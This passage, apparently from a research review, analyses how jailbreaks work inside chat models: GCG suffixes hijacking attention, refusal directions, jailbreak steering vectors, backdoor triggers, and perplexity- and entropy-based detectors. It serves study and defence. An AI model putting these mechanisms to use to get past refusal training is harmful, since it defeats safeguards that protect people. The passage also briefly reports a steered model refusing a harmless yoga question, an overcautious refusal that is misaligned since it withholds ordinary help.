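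AutoPrompt strings transfer less well. Rakotonirina and colleagues optimised five-token prompts for factual questions on one model and tested them on others, using 15 models in all. With strings optimised on BERT-base, BERT-base answered correctly 50% of the time, but the other 14 models did so only about 25% of the time (calculated from the published figures). Handwritten prompts averaged 21% on those 14 models, and strings optimised for each model averaged just over 31%. The transferred strings therefore kept roughly two fifths of the advantage that strings optimised for each model had over handwritten prompts. Even that gain may come partly from pushing models towards common answers, because always giving the most frequent answer for each relation would have scored 27%.

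Transfer improved when BERT-base proposed the candidate tokens and another model, T5-large, chose between them. Average accuracy over all 15 models rose from 26.9% to 29.5%, and the share of real English words in the strings rose from 82% to 86%. But strings from another pairing contained 89% real words and transferred almost no better, and strings from a third pairing transferred worse than those from either of its models alone. Rakotonirina and colleagues don't claim that real words cause the better transfer.

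Duan and colleagues also searched with two models at once, which favours strings that don't depend on the quirks of either. Their results therefore show that some optimised strings are general, but not that a typical one is.

Poor transfer between models is not good evidence that a prompt works through a distinct internal mechanism. Another model's tokenizer may split an invented word like "slalomgraphers" into different tokens. Prompts written by language models can also fail to transfer. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) used one model to generate irrelevant prompts that improved another's performance, and found that these prompts generally transferred poorly. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts optimised for chess puzzles helped in 31 of 49 combinations of source and target model and hurt in 16.

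If a prompt optimised on one model also works on others, its effect can't be due entirely to accidents of one network. But transfer doesn't show whether the models process the prompt through a pathway they also use for English or through a separate one, which Kervadec and colleagues suggested many models develop because they learn from similar text. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that attacks transfer more reliably between models with similar internal representations, but this fits both possibilities. Melamed and colleagues leave the question of how different models represent the same transferable prompt to future work.

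The most useful strings for that work would transfer between models without containing any obvious clue to their meaning. Familiar words could explain most of the transfer described here, but some adversarial suffixes transfer between chat models with little visible connection to the request.

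## Adversarial suffixes and attention in chat models

A single adversarial suffix can make a chat model comply with many unrelated harmful requests, so its effect can't depend on words that hint at the topic. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) contains probably the most detailed causal experiments on how such suffixes work. Its suffixes came from GCG, which here searches for a string that makes the model likely to begin its reply with agreement, such as "Sure, here is".

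The study collected 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B-it, a chat model with about two billion parameters, and used 741 harmful requests. It scored the replies on a graded scale, which distinguishes a useful answer from one that starts with "Sure" but contains nothing useful. It also checked its findings on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. All three models are small by current standards.

A suffix's *universality* is how well it works across many harmful requests. Most suffixes optimised for one request work poorly on others. In one batch, average universality was 35% in Qwen2.5, 11% in Gemma2 and 2% in Llama-3.1. A few suffixes work on a large share of requests, and the study examines what sets them apart.

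### Blocking the route through the template

In a chat prompt with an adversarial suffix, the harmful request comes first, then the suffix, then the chat template tokens and finally the reply. Since positions attend only backwards, the suffix can't change the model's vectors for the request. It can influence the reply only if the template tokens take in information from it or the reply tokens attend to it directly.

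Ben-Tov and colleagues tested these routes with attention knockout, a form of ablation that stops one group of positions from attending to another. When they stopped the template tokens from attending to the suffix, nearly all the attacks failed, even though the reply tokens could still attend to it. Most attacks still failed under this knockout when they wrote the agreeable opening of the reply for the model, so the suffix must do more than produce the word "Sure".

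This shows that the attack needs the route through the template tokens, but not that the route is specific to attacks. If a user writes "respond in caps" after a question, that instruction has to reach the reply by the same two routes. The knockout also nearly deletes the suffix at the point where the model chooses its first word, leaving a plain harmful request that a safety-trained model would be expected to refuse.

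### Copying a successful attack into a failed one

To test whether the same route is sufficient, the researchers used activation patching on 300 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair contained the same harmful request, but one had a suffix that worked and the other had a random suffix or a GCG suffix that failed. They ran the failed prompt and replaced the attention outputs at its template tokens, in every layer, with those from the successful run. The model then complied in most cases.

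Extending the patch to the first few tokens of the reply helped slightly more, but including later tokens added little. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore call the mechanism shallow. This fits earlier work by Qi and others, who found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a model's reply.

Part of this result follows from how transformers work. The template tokens are the same in both prompts, and only attention can bring in information from the rest of the prompt. If every attention output at a template position comes from the successful run, the residual stream there must match that run, and so must the first word of the reply.

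So the patched model starts by agreeing, as expected. The experiment also shows that it usually goes on to comply, even though the prompt it can attend to still contains the suffix that failed.

The patch also copies the whole attention output at a template token, which combines information from the suffix, the request and the template itself. The researchers reasonably attribute the effect to the suffix, because it was the only part of the prompt that differed. But the suffix could act partly by reducing how much information the template tokens take from the request, and this test can't separate that from what the suffix itself adds.

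### Measuring who contributes what

The dominance score measures how much each part of the prompt contributes to the attention output at the last template token, where the model predicts the first word of its reply. In each layer, this output is a sum of contributions from the tokens up to and including that one. Each contribution is a token's vector, transformed by an attention head's fixed weights and multiplied by an attention score between 0 and 1.

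Let Y be the total attention output and y the part that comes from one group of tokens, such as the suffix. The group's dominance is

D = (y · Y) / (Y · Y)

where the dot stands for the dot product. The score is high if the group contributes a large vector that points in the same direction as the total. The scores of all groups add up to 1.

Suppose the vectors had only two entries:

| Tokens | Contribution | Dot product with Y | Dominance |
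|---|---|---|---|
| Request | (1, 1) | 6 | 0.30 |
| Suffix | (3, 0) | 12 | 0.60 |
| Template and other tokens | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.10 |
| Total (Y) | (4, 2) | 20 | 1.00 |

Here the suffix has twice the dominance of the request. If the suffix instead contributed (9, 0), its dominance would rise to 0.87 and the request's would fall to 0.12, even though the request still contributed (1, 1).

Ben-Tov and colleagues write that GCG suffixes "suppress" the request, but a lower score for the request may only mean that the suffix's contribution has grown. It doesn't show that the suffix removes any information about the request. The drop can still affect later layers, because they receive a rescaled version of the residual stream in which a small contribution is hard to detect next to a huge one.

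The dominance measure also does not show what the suffix contributes, since two suffixes with equal dominance could push the model in different directions. It covers only attention, so it leaves out the feed-forward units that the OPT study counted.

### Six kinds of suffix

When the researchers added a suffix of exclamation marks to a request about building a bomb, the request kept its influence on the last template token. With a successful GCG suffix, the request's dominance began to fade after about the seventh layer, and the suffix dominated from about the fifteenth. They call this shift hijacking.

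They then compared six kinds of suffix on 30 harmful requests, averaging dominance over the upper half of the layers:

- random characters or words;
- irrelevant English, such as a historical fact;
- formatting instructions, such as "respond in caps";
- forceful but harmless instructions, for example to begin with a greeting;
- handwritten jailbreaks, which forcefully tell the model to agree and cooperate;
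- 100 GCG suffixes of varying universality.

GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as the other kinds, including handwritten jailbreaks. They also stood out against the most dominant suffixes the researchers found among harmless requests.

The random suffixes supply the control that the OPT study lacked. If disorder alone made a suffix dominant, random strings should have scored about as highly as GCG's. They did not, so the search has found something beyond oddness. (Because the score adds up the contributions of all tokens in a suffix, differences in length could also affect it.)

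The handwritten jailbreaks also had relatively high dominance, even though they are fluent English. This suggests that dominance varies by degree, with GCG suffixes near the top of the range, and that people can raise it somewhat by writing forcefully.

*Attention Slipping* (2025) reports a related change in four chat models with seven to nine billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1 and Gemma2 families. For each of 100 harmful requests, it measured attention to the request at the start and end of a 2,000-step GCG search. In Gemma2-9B, median attention to the request fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. The suffix had 60 tokens throughout, so its length can't explain the drop.

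### GCG suffixes that fail

Successful GCG suffixes could have high dominance because the model complied rather than because a search produced them. Failed GCG suffixes are therefore the most useful group in the comparison, since a search produced them too but the model didn't comply.

The study divides failed GCG suffixes into those that led the model to agree and then refuse, as in "Sure, I'll help you. I cannot.", and all other failures. GCG suffixes generally had high dominance scores, but the scores of the failed ones varied widely. The failed suffixes should all have scored high if dominance reflected only machine origin, and low if it reflected only success.

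The researchers also analysed the attempts that the model refused separately. Among these, suffixes with higher universality, meaning they work on more requests, still tended to have higher dominance. This is good evidence that dominance is more than a by-product of the model's decision to comply.

The score seems to measure how powerful a suffix generally is. GCG finds many powerful suffixes because it searches for them, but it also finds weak ones. The results don't suggest that a weak GCG suffix must look different from a forceful English one.

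### Dominance and universality

To examine the link between dominance and universality, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 350 GCG suffixes for Gemma2 and averaged each suffix's dominance over a set of requests. They used ten requests to find the layers where dominance best predicted universality, and 20 others to check the result.

Dominance in the first and last layers had no relationship with universality. The relationship was strongest in layers 18 to 21, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in layer 20 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). The other 20 requests gave similar values, so the choice of layer was not just due to luck. The pattern was similar even when dominance was measured on a single random request, and it was also similar in Qwen2.5.

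A correlation of 0.55 is moderate, accounting for about 30% of the variation in the suffixes' universality ranks. The most universal suffixes all had exceptionally high dominance, so the researchers called it an essential property of such suffixes. That is plausible for GCG suffixes in these models, but a suffix clearly needs more than high dominance.

The direction in which a suffix pushes the model probably matters too. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found that suffixes transfer better when they push activations further away from the refusal direction, whose strength correlates with refusing a request. Ben-Tov and colleagues' results were similar when they instead measured the suffix's contribution along one fixed direction, computed from the average difference between successful and failed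 attacks. Because that direction is the same for every prompt, this measure avoids the problem that one group's share must fall when another's rises.

### Weakening the strongest connections

The researchers then tested whether weakening the dominant connections would protect a model. For any prompt, they ranked the contributions that the user's tokens make to the template tokens by attention score, and scaled the top 1% down to a tenth of their size. This requires no further training and can be applied without knowing whether the prompt contains a suffix or where it is.

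They measured the effect on 1,500 GCG attacks and on two tests of ordinary ability: AlpacaEval, which rates replies to everyday instructions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Model | Attack success: before | After | AlpacaEval: before | After | MMLU: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 | 60.0% | 9.3% | 65.6% | 63.4% | 56.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 60.0% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 34.2% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
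| Llama-3.1 | 60.0% | 23.7% | 54.3% | 52.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |

Attack success fell by a factor of between 2.5 and 6.4, while scores on either test dropped by at most 2.2 points. That is a very good trade-off, but attacks still succeeded 24% of the time on Llama-3.1, which is far from safe. The initial 60% reflects how the researchers assembled the set of attacks, not how often GCG normally succeeds. The suffixes had also been found on unprotected models, so the figures don't show how well the method would work against an attacker who knew about it.

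This is more informative than the knockout about whether the output depends on different parts of the model for different kinds of prompt (the dependence claim), because the researchers applied the same rule to attacks and ordinary prompts. GCG attacks depended heavily on their few strongest connections, while ordinary answers hardly depended on theirs.

But the strongest 1% can be different connections in each prompt, so the result doesn't identify any part of the network that only attacks use. A successful attack is also easier to disrupt than an answer to a recipe request. The attack has to overcome the model's training to refuse, and weakening the attack slightly may be enough to make the model refuse, whereas a recipe request usually has no competing response.

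The intervention also changed a good deal of the wording in ordinary replies, although the researchers consider the change minimal. They compared replies from before and after the intervention using ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap in wording that gives identical texts a score of 1. The average scores were 0.55 to 0.70.

A fairer comparison would apply the same rule to a question followed by "respond in caps". If the model answered but stopped using capitals, GCG suffixes would seem to depend on these connections in the same way as any added instruction. If it still used capitals, the case that GCG suffixes are special would be stronger.

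### Strings placed before the request

All of these experiments put the optimised string after the request. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, February 2026) compared this with putting GCG strings before the request. The study used 100 harmful requests and five chat models with about seven billion parameters each, and GPT-4 judged whether the model had fully complied.

Across the five models, success rates ranged from 10% to 83% for strings optimised as prefixes and from 11% to 94% for those optimised as suffixes, and neither placement was better on every model. On Llama-2, prefixes succeeded on 35% of requests and suffixes on 40%.

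The researchers then examined attention in the successful attacks. With suffixes, the later layers attended more to the optimised string than to the request, consistent with Ben-Tov and colleagues' findings. With prefixes, most layers attended mainly to the request, even though the model complied. The optimised string received more attention in the earlier layers. The pattern was similar across the models.

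This doesn't directly contradict the findings on dominance, because the two studies measured different things. Eddoubi and colleagues averaged the attention that tokens in the reply paid to each token of the string or the request. Dominance concerns the template tokens, sums the contributions of a whole group, and accounts for the vectors that attention carries as well as the attention scores. A token with a modest attention score can still contribute a large vector. Eddoubi and colleagues did not block or patch anything, so they can't say which connections the prefix attacks needed.

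Token order may explain the difference. The request's tokens can attend to a prefix but not to a suffix, which comes after them, so only a prefix can affect the model's vectors for the request. If it changes those vectors in the early layers, the template and reply tokens would pick up its influence even while attending mainly to the request. The extra attention to the prefix in early layers fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. One could test it by blocking the request's tokens from attending to the prefix and checking whether the attack fails.

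An optimised string can defeat refusal without taking over most of the attention in later layers. The hijacking that Ben-Tov and colleagues found may depend as much on the string's position as on how it was produced. If so, hijacking is not a general sign of machine-optimised prompts.

### An ordinary route used to an extreme

Ben-Tov and colleagues describe the mechanism as "predominant and unique", and their results show that strong GCG suffixes make an unusually large contribution. However, every chat prompt uses the same route, from the user's message through the template tokens to the reply. Forceful English instructions also gain influence over the template tokens, but less than strong GCG suffixes do.

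*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks, which are tokens that receive disproportionately high attention from the tokens after them. In ordinary prompts, the first token, punctuation marks and chat template tokens are often sinks. Reducing the influence of the suffix sinks lowered attack success by up to 84%. The study ties the effect to the refusal direction and reports similar results for several models and attack methods. If this is right, GCG suffixes exploit an attention pattern that transformers already show on normal text.

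The activation claim therefore holds for strong GCG suffixes, and the evidence is stronger than for the prompts in OPT because random gibberish didn't have the same effect. The evidence on dependence shows that these attacks need a few very strong connections, but not that any of those connections are used only for gibberish. There is no good evidence here for the computation claim, that the model follows a different procedure. For now, it is better to say that these suffixes use an ordinary mechanism to an extreme degree.

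High dominance shows only that a suffix has a large influence at the template tokens. A GCG suffix and a handwritten jailbreak might still use that influence to change different things inside the model. Testing this requires comparing how the two kinds of attack change the model's representations of harm and refusal.

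## Optimised and handwritten jailbreaks compared

A fair comparison of handwritten and optimised jailbreaks has to be limited to attacks that succeed. Handwritten jailbreaks fail much more often, so if researchers compared all attempts, any internal difference could simply be the difference between refusing and complying. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), handwritten jailbreaks worked on 0.1% of a standard set of harmful requests to Llama-2 7B and 28.4% of those to Qwen 7B. GCG suffixes optimised separately for each request worked on 34.5% and 79.5%, respectively.

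### Finding the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they looked for a single direction in the residual stream whose strength correlates with whether the model refuses a request.

1. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through the model and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens after the instruction, in every layer.
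2. For each position and layer, they subtracted the average vector for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. Each difference was a candidate direction.
3. They tried out the candidates on 32 further instructions of each kind. They kept the one that best stopped refusals when they erased it and caused refusals when they added it, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible.

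To erase a direction r, scaled to length 1, they subtracted the part of each vector that lies along it:

new h = h − (h · r) r

Suppose the vectors had two entries, and the averages were (5, 3) for harmful instructions and (1, 3) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so r is (1, 0). Removing the part along r changes an instruction's vector from (6, 2) to (0, 2).

Erasing the direction at all layers and positions made the models comply with many harmful instructions they would otherwise have refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

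The "refusal direction" is named for what it does in these tests. It might represent harm or danger, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge, because step 2 compares harmful instructions with harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it didn't, using the newer Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and checks the resulting direction by adding and removing it.

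Later evidence gives less support to the idea that there is only one such direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and found that they differed. Safety refusals were more similar to each other than to refusals of unclear requests or of tasks beyond the model's abilities. But steering along any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too much. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and others had already found families of directions that can control refusal. A drop along one direction is therefore good evidence that refusal has weakened, but it doesn't identify everything an attack changes.

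### One suffix on Qwen 1.8B

Arditi and colleagues then examined a single adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat, the smallest of their models. They ran each of 128 harmful instructions unchanged, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They then measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the last token and the refusal direction. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

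The similarity was very high for the plain harmful instructions and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions. So gibberish alone did not weaken the refusal signal, but this optimised string did.

Cosine similarity can also fall if a suffix adds a large vector in an unrelated direction. In the example above, (6, 2) has a similarity of 0.95 with r. If a suffix changed it to (6, 12), the similarity would drop to 0.45, even though the part along r was still 6. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction also added sharply less to it. Their contribution doesn't shrink when other parts of the vector grow. The heads had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix, much as in the later work on attention dominance.

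The experiment used one model and one suffix, and Arditi and colleagues say it falls well short of a full explanation. It also included no handwritten jailbreaks, so it can't show whether successful ones lower the same signal.

A model can still represent a request as harmful when its refusal signal is weaker. Earlier work by Zou and others found that adversarial suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. *Minionese* cites later work by Zhao and others, who separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction and found that a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the harm.

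Word order partly explains this for suffixes, because the request's tokens can't attend to text that comes after them. A handwritten jailbreak that opens with a role-play can change how the model represents the request, but so could an optimised prefix. This difference would therefore come from the text's position, not from whether a person or an algorithm wrote it.

### Steering vectors from 25 types of jailbreak

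Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared 25 types of jailbreak. Two were machine-optimised, one using GCG suffixes tailored to each request and the other a single universal suffix. The rest were mostly handwritten templates, such as role-plays and lists of rules, along with simple changes to the request, like translating it into Italian or removing its vowels. The models were Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B, all now old.

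For each type, the researchers computed a *jailbreak vector*. They took the activations at the end of the instruction in a middle layer, subtracted those for the same request without the jailbreak, and averaged over many requests. The differences for individual requests clustered by jailbreak type. GCG formed its own cluster even though each request had a different string. But the handwritten types also formed clusters.

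They then subtracted a jailbreak vector while the model processed jailbreaks that had previously succeeded. Vectors derived from one type of jailbreak also worked against other types. The table shows how many of the attacks still succeeded, averaged over all the types tested in each model. The Italian averages are calculated from the published results for individual types.

| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen 14B |
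|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Handwritten "evil confidant" role-play | 0% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Handwritten request for a titled Wikipedia article | 13% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Translation into Italian | 36% | 15% | 4% |
| Random vector | 66% | 57% | 61% |

Vectors from handwritten jailbreaks also reduced the success of GCG attacks. With any handwritten type's vector, at most 15% of the GCG attacks succeeded in any of these models, compared with 60% to 70% with random vectors. Each of these results is based on only 20 attacks. GCG rarely succeeded in MPT, so the researchers used the universal suffix there instead and got similar results.

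Ball and colleagues conclude that the jailbreaks share a component. One of their reasons is that the jailbreak vectors resemble each other, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. But some similarity comes from the way they calculated the vectors. Let a and c be the average activations for two types of jailbreak, and b the average for the plain requests. The vectors are a − b and c − b, and both contain −b. If a, b and c had equal lengths and were all at right angles to each other, the similarity would be

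(a − b) · (c − b) / (|a − b| |c − b|) = |b|² / (2|b|²) = 0.5

Real activations are not at right angles to each other, so 0.5 isn't an exact baseline. But two jailbreaks with nothing in common could clearly produce similarities in the reported range.

The steering results have a related problem. Subtracting a − b also adds b, which moves the model back towards its state for a plain harmful request, which it refuses. This matters in Qwen, where translation into Italian jailbroke the model less than 1% of the time, yet subtracting the Italian vector stopped about 96% of the successful attacks. The vectors' success across jailbreak types in Qwen is therefore weak evidence of what makes a jailbreak work. In Vicuna 13B, the Italian vector was much weaker than most of the vectors from effective jailbreaks, which is better evidence that those vectors share something beyond the added b.

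The researchers also added jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests. The GCG vector made the models comply with 79% to 93% of them, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector. The vectors for several handwritten types were about as effective.

They also tested whether jailbreaks work by making a request seem harmless. Successful jailbreaks generally lowered the activations' similarity to a harmfulness direction, though much less in MPT than in Vicuna 13B. The size of the drop didn't correspond to how often a jailbreak worked. Two handwritten types that hid the request among innocent writing tasks caused the largest drops but were not the most successful. The "evil confidant" role-play succeeded 97% of the time in Qwen with a smaller drop.

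Handwritten jailbreaks differ in how much they change the harm signal. GCG was a distinct type, but these experiments don't show a general split between it and all the handwritten types.

### Probes that fail on other attacks

By contrast, *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) infers that different jailbreaks rely on distinct internal mechanisms rather than one universal direction. It trained probes on the activations from 10,800 jailbreak attempts, made with 35 attack methods, to predict which attempts would succeed. The probes were accurate on the kinds of attack they had been trained on, but how well they transferred to other kinds depended on the attack family.

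A probe's failure to transfer from handwritten to optimised jailbreaks doesn't by itself show that the two work by different mechanisms, because a probe learns whatever predicts success in its training data. Suppose role-plays succeed when they are long, and optimised suffixes succeed when they contain a certain kind of token. A probe trained on the role-plays may learn to detect length and then fail on the suffixes, even if both attacks switch off refusal in the same way.

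The study has some causal evidence. Interventions based on non-linear probes, which can respond to combinations of features, had larger and more reliable effects than those based on linear probes. This suggests that the features matter for a jailbreak's success and that a single direction misses some of them. The result fits more recent findings that refusal involves several directions.

Two handwritten role-plays may also belong to different attack families, and so may two automated searches. Poor probe transfer between families would therefore be evidence that models process optimised and handwritten prompts differently internally only if probes transferred well among handwritten families and among optimised ones, but badly from one group to the other.

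### Seven attacks on five models

*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covered a wider range of origins, with seven attacks. Three were automated searches: GCG, which produces gibberish, and AutoDAN and GPTFuzz, which produce readable text. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm, while GPTFuzz mutates templates that people wrote. In PAIR, two language models refine the jailbreak together, one writing it and the other evaluating it. DeepInception is a fixed template about stories within stories. ReNeLLM rewrites the request and embeds it in a task such as filling in a table, and CodeChameleon turns the request into a coding problem.

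The researchers tested two sizes each of Llama-2 and Vicuna, as well as Llama-3-8B. They trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from safe ones, then applied the probes to successful jailbreaks. In the early layers of Llama-2-7B, the probes classified most jailbreaks as safe. In the last layers, they still classified the attacks built from templates and rules (ReNeLLM, CodeChameleon and DeepInception) as safe, but they classified two fluent automated attacks (AutoDAN and PAIR) as harmful.

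They then looked for attention heads that push the model towards refusing or agreeing. For Llama-2-7B, they measured how much each head directly raised the score of "Sorry" relative to "Sure". One head (the refusal head) contributed most to refusing harmful requests, and another (the affirmation head) contributed most to agreeing to safe ones. The table gives each head's activation relative to a baseline of 1, which is the refusal head's activation on plain harmful requests and the affirmation head's activation on safe ones.

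| Prompt | Llama-2-7B: affirmation | Refusal | Vicuna-13B: affirmation | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe request | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| GCG (gradient search) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| GPTFuzz (mutated templates) | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| PAIR (written by a model) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
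| DeepInception (template) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| ReNeLLM (rewriting and templates) | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| CodeChameleon (code template) | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.87 |

On these two heads, GCG looks almost identical to PAIR in Llama-2-7B and very different from AutoDAN, although GCG and AutoDAN are both search methods. In Vicuna-13B, GCG is closest to DeepInception, a template. Across all five models, the closest match to GCG is PAIR twice, DeepInception twice and CodeChameleon once, and never AutoDAN or GPTFuzz. PAIR also selects prompts by their effect, so it could be counted as an optimised attack, but a template is still the closest match in the other three models.

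He and colleagues write that all the jailbreaks strengthen the affirmation head. They also write that all of them suppress the refusal head, but in their own measurements of Llama-2-7B, that head was as active with GCG and PAIR as on a plain harmful request. GCG seems to have succeeded there because agreement outweighed refusal. When they decoded the layers for one GCG prompt, "Sorry" and "Sure" were both among the top words, and "Sure" ranked higher in the last few layers.

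This also differs from Qwen 1.8B, where the heads that normally supported refusal contributed much less when the suffix was present. The two studies measured different heads in different ways, so they don't contradict each other. But GCG suffixes don't seem to have one fixed internal signature to compare with that of handwritten jailbreaks.

Some of the differences in the table may come from how the replies begin. The measurements concern the model's first word, and some jailbreaks, including one AutoDAN prompt, make the model apologise before it complies. The affirmation head would probably not be strongly active just before an apology, even though all of these attacks eventually succeeded.

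The study also reports correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between a jailbreak's safety score on the probe and how far it shifted the two heads. These correlations are less impressive than they seem, because the researchers used the probes' directions to choose the words for scoring the heads. The researchers also did not ablate the heads, so the correlations are not evidence that either kind of attack depends on them.

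### A control with matched answers

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, matched the answers much more closely, though for a different purpose. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. To remove an unknown backdoor, their defence adds a second one with a known trigger, then trains the model to refuse despite that trigger. This mostly removed the unknown backdoor too, and they suggest this is because the two share internal mechanisms.

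To test this, they recorded how each trigger changed the model's activations on a prompt, and measured the cosine similarity between the changes. The two triggers were the word "BadMagic" and a random string of letters, both trained into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to make it answer harmful requests. The changes were very similar, but this could have been because the answers were similar. So the researchers added a GCG suffix that produced harmful answers without further training.

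The comparison covers the 16 examples for which all three methods led to answers with similar meanings. The changes caused by the two triggers resembled each other more than either resembled the change caused by GCG, particularly in the middle and later layers. Measuring all the changes from the same plain prompt raises all three similarities in much the same way, so it doesn't explain the gap.

Sixteen examples can be enough to show that a large difference exists on the prompts tested. If the triggers were more alike on all 16, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 65,536, assuming both outcomes were equally likely for each prompt. But the paper reports averages and standard deviations by layer, not how many of the 16 followed the pattern. Sixteen prompts also can't establish how large the gap would be on other requests or in other models. If the researchers reused the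 same suffix, the prompts are not 16 independent samples of what GCG can produce.

The bigger problem is that the two triggers had more in common with each other than with GCG, so it's not surprising that GCG was the one that differed. The researchers trained both triggers into the model at the same time, for the same purpose and with the same method, which could easily have led the model to process them in the same way. Both triggers were also short strings inserted into the instruction, whereas GCG adds a longer string at the end.

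The result therefore shows that two ways of getting the same answer can change the activations differently, but it is not evidence about human prompts. A handwritten jailbreak might differ from the backdoors just as much as GCG does. One could test this by applying the same method to two GCG suffixes and two handwritten jailbreaks that all lead to similar answers. If origin matters, prompts of the same type should be more similar internally than prompts of different types. Ideally, the test would also include a fluent optimised attack, in case any difference comes from gibberish versus English rather than from origin.

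### Different routes or different mechanisms?

These studies could mean that the attacks begin with different mechanisms but lead to the same loss of refusal, or that their mechanisms differ throughout.

Successful jailbreaks of both kinds share a loss of refusal partly by definition. When a model complies with a harmful request, other signals have usually outweighed those that track refusal. Steering that restores refusal should also work however the model came to comply. A jailbreak vector that works on several types of attack is therefore not evidence that those attacks disabled refusal in the same way.

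This result still counts against the strongest version of the second reading. If GCG suffixes made a model comply by bypassing refusal altogether, vectors from handwritten jailbreaks should not have stopped them so reliably. In both cases, the model still had a working refusal mechanism that the researchers could reactivate from a middle layer.

The main evidence for differences throughout is the probes that didn't transfer and the backdoor control, and both have simpler explanations. The active refusal head in Llama-2-7B is better evidence that refusal can fail in more than one way, either because its signal weakens or because a stronger signal towards agreement outweighs it. But PAIR's fluent prompts had the same effect on that head as GCG's gibberish.

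The more plausible reading is that jailbreaks cause the same loss of refusal in different ways, and these don't seem to divide into one set for optimised prompts and another for handwritten ones. The activation claim holds for GCG as one type of attack among many, since its effects form a recognisable cluster. These studies give no good evidence for the dependence claim, because none found a part of the network that successful optimised jailbreaks need and successful handwritten ones don't.

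## Detecting adversarial prompts from text and from activations

A defender can build a detector without knowing whether the model processes gibberish by a distinct mechanism, as long as some measurable property separates the prompts they want to catch from those of ordinary users. But it matters which of three things the detector looks for. *Machine origin* means that an automated search or another model wrote the prompt, *attack intent* means that someone designed it to get around the model's safety training, and *harmful content* means that it asks for something dangerous.

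| Prompt | Machine origin | Attack intent | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised string for classifying film reviews | Yes | No | No |
| Handwritten role-play that asks for malware | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plain request for malware | No | No | Yes |
| Request for malware with a GCG suffix | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A perfect detector of machine origin would block the film-review string and allow the role-play, the opposite of what most defenders want.

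### Perplexity filters

Alon and Kamfonas (2023) and Jain et al. (2023) separately studied filters that use only the probability of a prompt's text and reject prompts with unusually high perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the average surprise of the tokens, where a token's surprise is −log p and p is the probability the model gave to that token.

Suppose a request has 40 tokens with an average surprise of 3, which gives a perplexity of about 20. A GCG suffix of 20 tokens with an average surprise of 9 raises the overall average to 5 and the perplexity to about 148, so a filter can easily catch it. A fluent suffix of the same length with an average surprise of 3.5 raises the perplexity only to about 24.

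Unlike GCG, some later searches also reward readability. One of them, AutoDAN, chooses each new token for both its effect and how natural it sounds. (The genetic algorithm from the comparison of seven jailbreaks is a different method with the same name.) AdvPrompter trains a small language model to write the suffixes.

A long request can also mask a gibberish suffix. If the request had 400 tokens, the suffix would raise the whole prompt's perplexity only to about 27. A windowed filter avoids this by averaging over short stretches of text and flagging the prompt if any stretch is improbable enough. It still misses suffixes that stay probable throughout, and it can flag harmless prompts that contain technical language or switch between languages.

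### Adding up small changes in entropy

A fluent suffix may still make the model slightly more uncertain over many tokens. Alshaalan and Rodrigues built a detector that adds up these small changes, measured by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Unlike perplexity, this entropy doesn't depend on which token actually comes next.

The detector first runs on the system prompt, the fixed instructions that an operator places before every conversation. It takes the median entropy there, m, and a measure of the typical deviation from that median, s. For each token of the user's message, it then computes

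Z = (H − m) / s

W = max(0, previous W + Z − k)

where H is the entropy and k is a constant that the researchers set to zero in their main tests. W starts at zero, and the detector raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold h. Statisticians call this rule CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, and it dates from 1954.

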